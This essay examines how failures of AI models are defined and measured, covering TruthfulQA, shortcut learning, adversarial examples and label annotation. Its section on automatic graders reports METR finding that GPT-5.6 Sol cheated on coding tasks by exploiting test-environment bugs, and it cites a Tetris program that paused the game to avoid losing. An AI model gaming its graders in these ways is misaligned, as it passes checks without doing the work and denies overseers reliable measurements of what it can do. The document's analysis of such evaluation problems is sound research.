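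*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the label. With true labels, it is one minus the ideal-based failure rate, so Model A scores highest. If each label instead came from a person chosen at random, Model C would score highest, not Model B, even though the labels would have the frequencies of the population. Model A would match the label 30% of the time, Model B 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and Model C 70%. Accuracy is highest when a model always gives the answer most likely to match, so reproducing the less common answers doesn't improve a model's score.

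The *log score* rewards a matching distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred, averaged over many answers. If the answers come from people, the expected score is highest when q equals p. Language models learn from text by minimizing the negative of this score, called log loss or cross-entropy. Model B's expected loss on the misconception question is 0.61. Models A and C have an infinite expected loss because each gives zero probability to an answer that some people give. If each gave its preferred answer a probability of 99%, the expected loss would be 3.23 for Model A and 1.39 for Model C. The truthful model does worst because most of the answers it has to predict are false. If the log score used true labels, Model A would do best.

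Log loss penalizes a model more heavily than total variation does for what it leaves out. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an otherwise perfect model would have infinite *perplexity*, a measure based on log loss, if it were unable to produce just one sentence in the test set. Its total variation would hardly change. But perplexity is too lenient about bad sentences, because it penalizes a model very little for occasionally producing them.

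*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. An evaluator has to say what the probabilities are about. Model B's 70% for the popular answer is well calibrated as a prediction of what a person will say, but badly calibrated as a degree of confidence that the answer is true, because over many such questions the answers it rates at 70% would never be true. Calibration isn't enough for a good score on either definition, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones.

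Evaluations also differ in how they score a model that declines to answer. Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular evaluations they checked gave no credit for such answers. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a threshold of 90%, a model loses 9 points for an error, so guessing raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%. This is still an ideal-based evaluation, but it penalizes a false answer more than a missing one.

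### Four kinds of answer

An answer can be common or rare among people, and it can meet the standard or not. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, provides material for all four combinations. The table relies on assumptions about which answers are common, because the researchers didn't measure this.

| Question | Answer | Common among people? | Meets the standard? | Evaluation that objects to it |
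|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | It breaks. | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | You have seven years of bad luck. | Yes | No | Ideal-based |
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | No comment. | No | Yes | Distribution-based |
| What is 1,241 × 123? | 14,812 | No | No | Both |

The last column describes a model that gives the common answers about as often as people do and also regularly gives the rare ones. A distribution-based evaluation would count even "It breaks" as a failure if the model gave no other answer. "No comment" counts as truthful because Lin and colleagues require only that an answer avoid asserting anything false.

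The two false answers probably have different causes. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave 14,812 as the product because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough from its training text. Its largest version gave the answer about bad luck, which people often write. Lin and colleagues call this second kind an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. They expected larger models to make the first kind of error less often but the second kind more often, because larger models fit their training text better.

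This prediction agrees with the trade-off. A model's failure rate, measured against the ideal, can differ from the text's error rate by at most the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the text's. As the model gets closer to the text, its failure rate must therefore approach the text's error rate, which is high for questions about popular misconceptions.

### What TruthfulQA found and where it stands now

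TruthfulQA defines truth strictly by an ideal. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false however many people believe it. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. To make the questions difficult, they tested an initial set on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380, which they didn't test.

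In the original 2021 results, the best model was a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Part of the smaller models' advantage came from giving less information. For example, "You smash a mirror" is a true but uninformative answer to the mirror question. If only answers that are both true and informative are counted, the best model's score falls to 21% and the human's to 87%.

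Lin and colleagues also checked whether their questions were confusing. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. Both results suggest that the models' errors came mostly from the misconceptions, not the phrasing.

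TruthfulQA records which answers are true and which are false but not how often people give them, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how far a model is from people. The human score of 94% is not a reference distribution, though it can easily be mistaken for one. It comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, so it doesn't measure how many people believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck. TruthfulQA's main test also uses only the model's most likely answer to each question, which is enough to check for false answers but leaves out most of q.

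The early scores no longer describe current models. Lin, Chua and Evans reported in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test, although they had no human score for that version. The most capable models now often had the highest scores. Even base models seemed to improve with size, though the researchers were unsure whether this also held when models had to write their own answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues also describe current models as approaching the human baseline in *Judging by the Cover* (2026).

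Training after the initial text-prediction stage probably explains much of the improvement. Lin, Chua and Evans found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It moves a model from something like model B towards model A, and so away from the text it first learned to imitate.

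Base models may have improved on TruthfulQA because they have seen the test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. A model that has read a question together with its true answer can get it right by imitation, because the true answer has become a likely continuation. This is a guess, but if it's right, the falsehoods are no longer the imitative answers that the test was built around.

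A model can also pick true answers in the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA without knowing anything about the subject. The original version gave one true answer and several false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and its options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so a model can rule out both. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

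Lin, Chua and Evans responded with the new version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the original, which the researchers took as evidence that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. But the new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negative words, without showing it the questions. The classifier identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones.

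That pattern comes partly from the test's subject. People who believe a superstition think something will happen, so the true answer is often that nothing will. On a test made only of misconceptions, a model could do well by contradicting whatever people usually say, without being able to tell truth from falsehood. It would do badly on ordinary trivia, where the usual answer is right, so the control questions from 2021 are a useful addition.

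Namjoo and colleagues also tested how relying on these surface features affects a system's accuracy. They used the full benchmark to train a classifier based on a small Llama model, then gave it new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one. It chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, which left out those whose surface features most revealed the answer, it chose correctly 45.0% of the time. That is still below the 50% expected by chance, so removing those pairs only partly solved the problem.

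Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Lin and colleagues gave an outside researcher 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, the researcher disagreed with their labels on 7%, though they suspect some of these disagreements were hasty mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A model that gives the current true answer to such a question meets the standard but is marked wrong. For models at 58% accuracy, a few bad labels hardly mattered. For models near 94%, they could account for much of the remaining error, so small differences between the best scores mean little.

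### Failing by comparison with a person

Some researchers define failure by comparison with a human's output. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, search for conditions under which models do badly, such as darkened images or particular words in a prompt. They say that a model has failed under some conditions if

Δ(m(human output), m(model output)) > ε

where m is a scoring function, Δ is the discrepancy between the two scores, and ε is how large a discrepancy the evaluator will tolerate. The human output can be a stored label or a judgment that someone gives during the test. Sagar and colleagues treat it as an expectation of what the output should be, which makes the definition ideal-based in intention.

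Whether it is ideal-based in practice depends on where the human output comes from and how the evaluator measures the discrepancy. Suppose the human output in the misconception example is a randomly chosen person's answer, and m gives 1 to a true answer and 0 to a false one. If Δ is the human's score minus the model's, a model fails only when it answers falsely and the person answers truly. The failure rates are then 0 for Model A, 0.21 for Model B and 0.3 for Model C. The models rank in the same order as under the ideal-based definition, but a model that is always wrong fails only 30% of the time, because the people it is compared with are usually wrong too.

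Sagar and colleagues also allow measures such as squared error, which count a difference in either direction. Under these measures, Model A fails whenever the person is wrong. Its failure rate is 0.7, compared with 0.42 for Model B and 0.3 for Model C, so the model that always repeats the misconception has the lowest failure rate. Accuracy against a random person's answer ranks the models in the same order, and that ranking fits neither definition.

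Their own experiments use several kinds of human output. For image classification, they compare the model's answer with the dataset's label. For image generation, people rate how good and how biased the pictures are, applying a standard that nobody has written down in detail. For summarization, the score is BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference, in this case a person's summary. A summary can score badly because it is poor or because it differs from what one person chose to write. People summarize the same article so differently that many of them would also fail under a strict enough ε.

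## Is a model wrong if it fits the examples but misses the concept?

The formulas for failure apply only if the evaluator can score any output, either because the standard covers it or because someone has observed how often people produce it. Developers usually start with only a limited set of labelled examples. Many concepts fit any such set but differ on other cases. A model can learn one of these concepts when its developers had another in mind, and they can't detect the difference from its score on similar examples.

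*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could sort these pictures correctly: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places. It had learned the position rule, which nothing in the training pictures ruled out.

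Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a *shortcut*. It works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The *intended solution* works on both. Which rule a model learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the shortcut based on position.

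One can classify a new case by the concept that the examples illustrate or by the boundary that separated them from everything else, and the two can give different answers. In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, which was enough to tell humans from the other animals that an Athenian was likely to meet. Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, and Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. Plato already had a concept of a human from the people he had met, so he could tell at once that the chicken wasn't one. His original definition covered the chicken because it only separated humans from the animals that were around when he wrote it.

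A model that fails on unfamiliar data has often learned only a boundary separating its training examples. People can extend the concept because they relate new examples to other things they know. Someone who has seen a single dog, sitting down, will recognize it standing up because they have watched other animals move. A network trained only on the labelled pictures may lack that kind of knowledge.

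### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this problem using 57,868 wildlife camera images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at the same sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. It misclassified 19.06% of the images from the familiar sites and 41.04% of those from the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so a difference in species probably doesn't explain the gap.

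The classifier's reliance on scenery probably explains part of the gap. Beery and colleagues also show a commercial recognition system that labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but offered "beach" and "seashore" for cows by the sea. Scenery can't easily explain the whole gap, though. When the researchers cropped the classifier's pictures to the animal, the error rate was 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Differences in lighting, or the strip of background left around the animal, may explain some of the rest.

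Both definitions can count these errors as failures. A biologist would call the animal a coyote at either kind of site, so a distribution-based evaluation penalizes the classifier if its reference population includes pictures from the new sites. But someone has to decide to include those pictures and then label them. An evaluator who starts from the ideal, that the classifier should name whatever animal is in the picture, knows before seeing a new site that a coyote there should be labeled a coyote.

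These results come from a 2018 classifier, but the problem persists. *WildIng* (2026) still uses Beery and colleagues' pictures to test whether models work when the region changes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading patterns of this kind. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they hadn't been trained on, but lowered their overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally rely on shortcuts. Another reading is that shortcuts are often good evidence. Most cows stand on grass, so a model that learns to disregard grass loses information that usually helps.

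### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied patterns that, unlike the grass, people can't see. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph of a cat, that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier now mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors come from patterns that really predict the labels, whereas earlier researchers tended to regard the errors as aberrations.

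They define a *feature* as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker could make:

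average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. The researchers chose to count changes as small when people wouldn't notice them, so the definition depends on human perception through δ. Ordinary training lacks the second condition and rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label.

To separate the two kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For the "robust" dataset, they used a classifier that had undergone *adversarial training*, which is training on images altered to mislead the classifier as much as possible. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in the classifier's last internal layer as the first image did. They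 gave the result the first image's label. The new picture should contain the features that the classifier relied on, while everything else came from an unrelated image and couldn't predict the label.

They made the "non-robust" dataset in the same way but with an ordinary classifier. Most of its pictures looked like the randomly chosen images, so most of the labels seemed wrong to a person. They then trained new classifiers on each dataset by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test images. The attack limits in the table are the maximum allowed values for the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

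| Training method and data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary classifier much harder to fool, though it was still far easier to fool than one with adversarial training. The result in the last row is more surprising, because that classifier learned from pictures that looked mislabelled and still identified 87.68% of normal pictures.

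Another experiment used images whose visible and invisible patterns indicated different classes. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would put it in the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class. Pictures of cats, for example, were labelled "deer". A person who learned from this set would conclude that "deer" means cat, and would get almost everything wrong on the original test. A new classifier trained on the set got 43.7% right on that test, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, so that the visible content neither helped nor misled, accuracy was 63.3%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 33.4% and 62.0%.

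Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. If patterns that people can't see predict the label on normal images, using them is an error only relative to the human concept of a cat. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, bluntly concludes that it is people's own problem if the test suite didn't imply the behaviour they wanted.

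The experiments support the first part of this argument well. Classifiers trained on the invisible patterns did better than chance on normal images, so the patterns must carry real information about the classes. But it doesn't follow that only someone with an ideal of a cat can object to the errors. The labels are people's judgments, and the same people would call the altered picture a cat. An evaluator who defines "cat" by what people call cats can therefore count the classifier's answer as a failure, if altered pictures belong to the reference population. The experiments show that the original examples don't determine whether altered pictures belong to that population.

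There are also tasks where a classifier shouldn't use only the patterns people use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than humans. If a pattern doctors can't see in a scan predicts a disease at every hospital, ignoring it would make the classifier less accurate. They also describe a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, then relied on how common pneumonia was there. That pattern was predictive too, but it failed at new hospitals.

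### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the mislabelled-image experiments. The remaining disagreement was mostly about what the results mean.

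Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the classifiers could have learned from faint traces of robust features in the alterations, such as a hint of the target animal's shape. He estimated that these traces explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy when the new classes were random. He found no evidence of this in the cats-as-deer version, where the robust features point to the wrong answer, so that version is the stronger evidence.

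Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered pictures in ways that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. On a freshly trained classifier, the alterations produced the intended error only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks under the same limit on the size of the change. A classifier trained on the altered pictures with shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats, scored 2.5% on the normal test because it had learned the shifted labels, as a person would have. The alterations contained no useful pattern, so they exploited a defect in one particular classifier.

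His results for ordinary attacks also complicate the original finding. Under one limit on the alterations, a classifier trained on the shifted labels gave the answer that fits the visible content more often (40.4%) than the one that fits the invisible pattern (23.7%). Under another limit, the answer that fits the invisible pattern was more common (33.2% versus 27.3%). Classifiers can therefore learn the invisible patterns, but whether they rely on them more than on visible content depends on how the attack works.

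Nakkiran has a more fundamental objection, that the definition is vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it throughout the data distribution. Two functions that agree on all the data can still give different outputs on altered images, just as shape and position stopped agreeing when the stars moved. If he is right, we can't tell which features are robust from the data distribution alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but maintain that fixing the bugs won't make a classifier secure, since the useful non-robust features will remain.

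Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by comparing the classifier under attack with four others that differed only in their random starting points. An attack that also changes the others' answers has probably altered a pattern in the data, while one that barely affects them has exploited a bug. By their loosest threshold, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary classifier exploited bugs when each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255.

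They also trained a classifier on their version of the robust dataset. It was right only 2.0% of the time under the larger attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. The 2023 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had taken a similar gap to mean that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had come back, although the dataset was built to exclude them. They conclude that a dataset doesn't determine the features by itself, because these also depend on how the model processes its input.

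Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called *superposition*. The overlapping features usually interfere with each other only a little, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them so that their combined interference activates another feature. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. If they are right, a classifier under attack detects features that the picture doesn't have, which looks like a malfunction whichever concept of "cat" the evaluator uses.

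The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to fit into the same space. In an artificial dataset where it was known which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Automatic graders and cheating

Graders can have the same weakness as classifiers. Suppose a coding task is graded by automatic checks. People who honestly try to do the task and pass the checks have usually done it, so the checks separate good attempts from bad ones. But if the checks have been tried only on honest attempts, a new kind of attempt can pass without doing the task, as the plucked chicken passed for a human. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead paused the game so that it would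 never lose.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

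METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
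|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

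The three treatments reflect different ideas of success. Counting cheating as success widens the concept to include whatever the grader passes. Counting it as failure requires the model to do the task as intended, which is sensible for judging whether someone could rely on the model to do the work. As a measure of what the model is able to do, however, 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

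Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the enormous confidence interval. It could also bias the result. If the model cheats mainly on tasks that it would otherwise fail, discarding those runs removes its failures and makes it look more capable. To check for this bias, METR would need attempts at the same tasks in which the model didn't cheat.

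### Does stating the ideal solve the problem?

Even if an evaluator states what counts as success, instead of leaving a grader or a set of examples to define it, someone has to interpret that statement in new cases. For example, someone has to decide whether METR's rule against disallowed strategies covers a strategy that nobody foresaw. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that it is mostly impossible to formalize for complex problems, which is why developers train models on examples.

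Interpretations of a standard can also drift. Suppose an evaluator lets a model consult published code for one task, then adapt it for the next, and later submit it unchanged because that seems only slightly different from adapting it. Someone who had considered the last case first might have called it cheating. The standard's meaning would then depend on the order in which the cases arose, even though its wording stayed the same.

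An ideal can settle a good deal in advance, though not everything. "Play Tetris well" is vague about how to weigh speed against caution, but it clearly rules out pausing the game forever. It also gives the evaluator a reason to fix a grader that rewards the pause. The grader's past results can't provide that reason if every earlier player was trying to win.

A defender of the distribution-based definition could answer that the evaluator doesn't need an ideal, because they can ask people whether pausing counts as playing well and add those judgments to the reference distribution. That would work, and people would probably agree almost unanimously. It would help less with the published code, where people might well disagree, but writing down "do the task as intended" wouldn't resolve their disagreement either.

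## Do annotators' labels record correct answers or people's judgments?

Whether a label records a correct answer or a person's judgment depends largely on the instructions annotators receive. A social media company can ask them whether a post breaks the company's hate speech policy, or whether they personally find the post hateful. Either way, the dataset will contain posts marked "hateful" and "not hateful", and someone who downloads it can't tell from the labels which question the annotators answered.

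*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these two approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, written guidelines state one belief about what counts as hateful, and annotators apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive labels suit an ideal-based definition, with the guidelines as the standard, while descriptive labels can provide a reference distribution of judgments.

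To show the difference between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the prescriptive group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. The control group got the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition.

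| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

*Fleiss' kappa* corrects agreement for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures imply that two people in the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time if they had labeled at random in the same proportions, so agreement of 74% is only slightly better than chance.

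Members of the control group, who had only a one-line definition, agreed with each other no more than people who were reporting their feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group had apparently used its own opinions too, which is a concern for anyone who builds a test from a one-line definition. Röttger and colleagues think that many existing datasets have this problem, because their creators neither encouraged personal judgment nor ruled it out. The resulting labels don't reflect one belief consistently, and researchers can't reliably use them to study how beliefs differ.

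Detailed guidelines suit a company that already has a policy and wants a model to apply it. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. And because the guidelines put the belief behind the labels in writing, outsiders can object to it. But someone has to choose that belief, possibly without consulting the people it affects, and annotators need time and training to apply a long document. No guidelines cover every post, so annotators still have to use their own judgment on some. High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines are right, because if they omit a slur, annotators who follow them carefully will all label it wrongly.

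Descriptive labels show who holds which view. In one study, young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. In another, people in eight countries judged sexually explicit language differently but agreed in their judgments of support for mass murder. An evaluator can use such labels to estimate how acceptable a model's decisions would be to its users. The main drawback is that a representative sample of opinion on each post requires dozens or hundreds of annotators. One study recruited 641 people but asked them about only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual label reflects a minority view or a careless mistake.

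### Reporting features and judging violations

If a guideline is clear, it seems a developer could ask people only for the relevant facts and let a computer apply the rule, instead of asking them whether something breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods produce the same labels. They invented four codes, each listing three features, and an object breaks a code if it has any of them.

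| Setting | Objects | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Outfits, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Food, for a school | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Dogs, for an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
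| Comment | Posts on a discussion forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 objects for each code and 20 labels for each object in each condition. In the descriptive condition, participants answered yes or no for each of three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. In the normative condition, participants read the code, judged whether the object violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

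The two methods should logically give the same result, but participants who reported features produced more violations. Among them, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was higher by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. For individual objects, the difference could go the other way. Ignoring direction, the difference was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets.

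A separate statistical test on each object found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Such a test can find differences in up to about 5% of objects by chance, so the evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000 of them. Significant differences were generally more common among contentious objects, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the descriptive labels. Among contentious meals, 63% showed a significant difference.

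The labels may have differed because only the people judging violations knew the setting. Someone who knows that an outfit is for the office may have a different idea of "high skin exposure" from someone who imagines a party. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which participants still reported only features but knew the purpose, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". Their labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments. The extra context had no significant effect for meals and pets, and for comments it increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

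Two smaller checks ruled out other explanations. Participants gave much the same verdicts when asked whether an object complied with the code instead of whether it violated the code, and when they reported the features before the verdict instead of after.

The difference between the two kinds of labels also affected the models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either feature reports or direct verdicts, then tested them on new objects, using people's direct verdicts as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more objects as violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.54%, while switching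 to a larger model and keeping the feature-based labels improved it by only 2.12%.

This comparison favours the direct verdicts because the test used the same kind of label. If the test had used the mechanically applied rule, the models trained on feature reports would probably have scored higher. The experiment shows that training labels should match the labels a system will have to reproduce, but it can't show which kind is correct. The size of the gap may also not be typical, since the researchers selected objects that arguably had at least one feature, while a real dress code would mostly apply to clothes that nobody would argue about.

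The researchers strongly suspect that developers routinely use factual labels to train systems that judge people. Companies disclose so little about their labelling, however, that the researchers could name only a few examples, including a system that checks clothing on construction sites.

### Which labels were wrong?

The names in this experiment can mislead. Balagopalan and colleagues call the direct verdicts "normative" because participants were judging an object against a norm, but the dataset contains the share of 20 people who found a violation, which is a distribution of human verdicts. The researchers applied the literal standard, the if-then rule, mechanically to the answers they call "descriptive". An evaluator who picks the "normative" labels to get an ideal-based test would therefore get something closer to a distribution-based one.

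The people who gave verdicts seem to have had a stricter idea of what counts as "large" or "high in sugar", since they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the people who had no code to apply. The code doesn't say what size counts as large, so neither group contradicted it. Someone who saw a large dog but found no violation because it looked well behaved would be wrong, since the code prohibits large dogs, but people mostly don't seem to have noticed a feature and then excused it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they may have adjusted their feature reports to fit a verdict they had already given.

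The mechanical rule could have added some violations. Suppose people wrongly report an absent feature 5% of the time. With three features, the rule would find a violation in about 14% of objects that have none of them (1 − 0.95³), whereas a single question about the violation gives a participant only one chance to make a mistake. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains, but such errors would produce a gap in the direction that the researchers found.

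They prefer an explanation based on the harm that mistakes cause. Someone who wrongly calls a dog aggressive has only described it badly, but someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. If a false accusation is k times as bad as a missed violation, a person should find a violation only when its probability is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 75% for someone who thinks false accusations are three times as bad, and 50% for someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad. People with the lower threshold would find more violations, particularly in close cases. If this explanation is right, the people giving verdicts were applying a burden of proof that wasn't in the code, and an evaluator who wants one can write it into the standard.

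The researchers say the direct verdict is arguably the correct label when a system is meant to automate human judgment, but they leave open whether people should establish the facts first. Juries usually give a verdict without reporting separate findings of fact. Direct verdicts seem right for a landlord who wants a system to decide as a reasonable caretaker would. A landlord who wants no large dogs in the building at all has a reason to prefer the mechanical rule, but would do better to set a maximum weight and ask how much the dog weighs than to collect 20 opinions about a photograph.

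### The case for keeping disagreement

Dataset creators usually combine several people's labels into one, often by majority vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single true answer and treats disagreement as noise. She uses the term *human label variation* for disagreement that arises when a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. A *label error*, by contrast, is a label that is wrong by the standard the item was meant to test.

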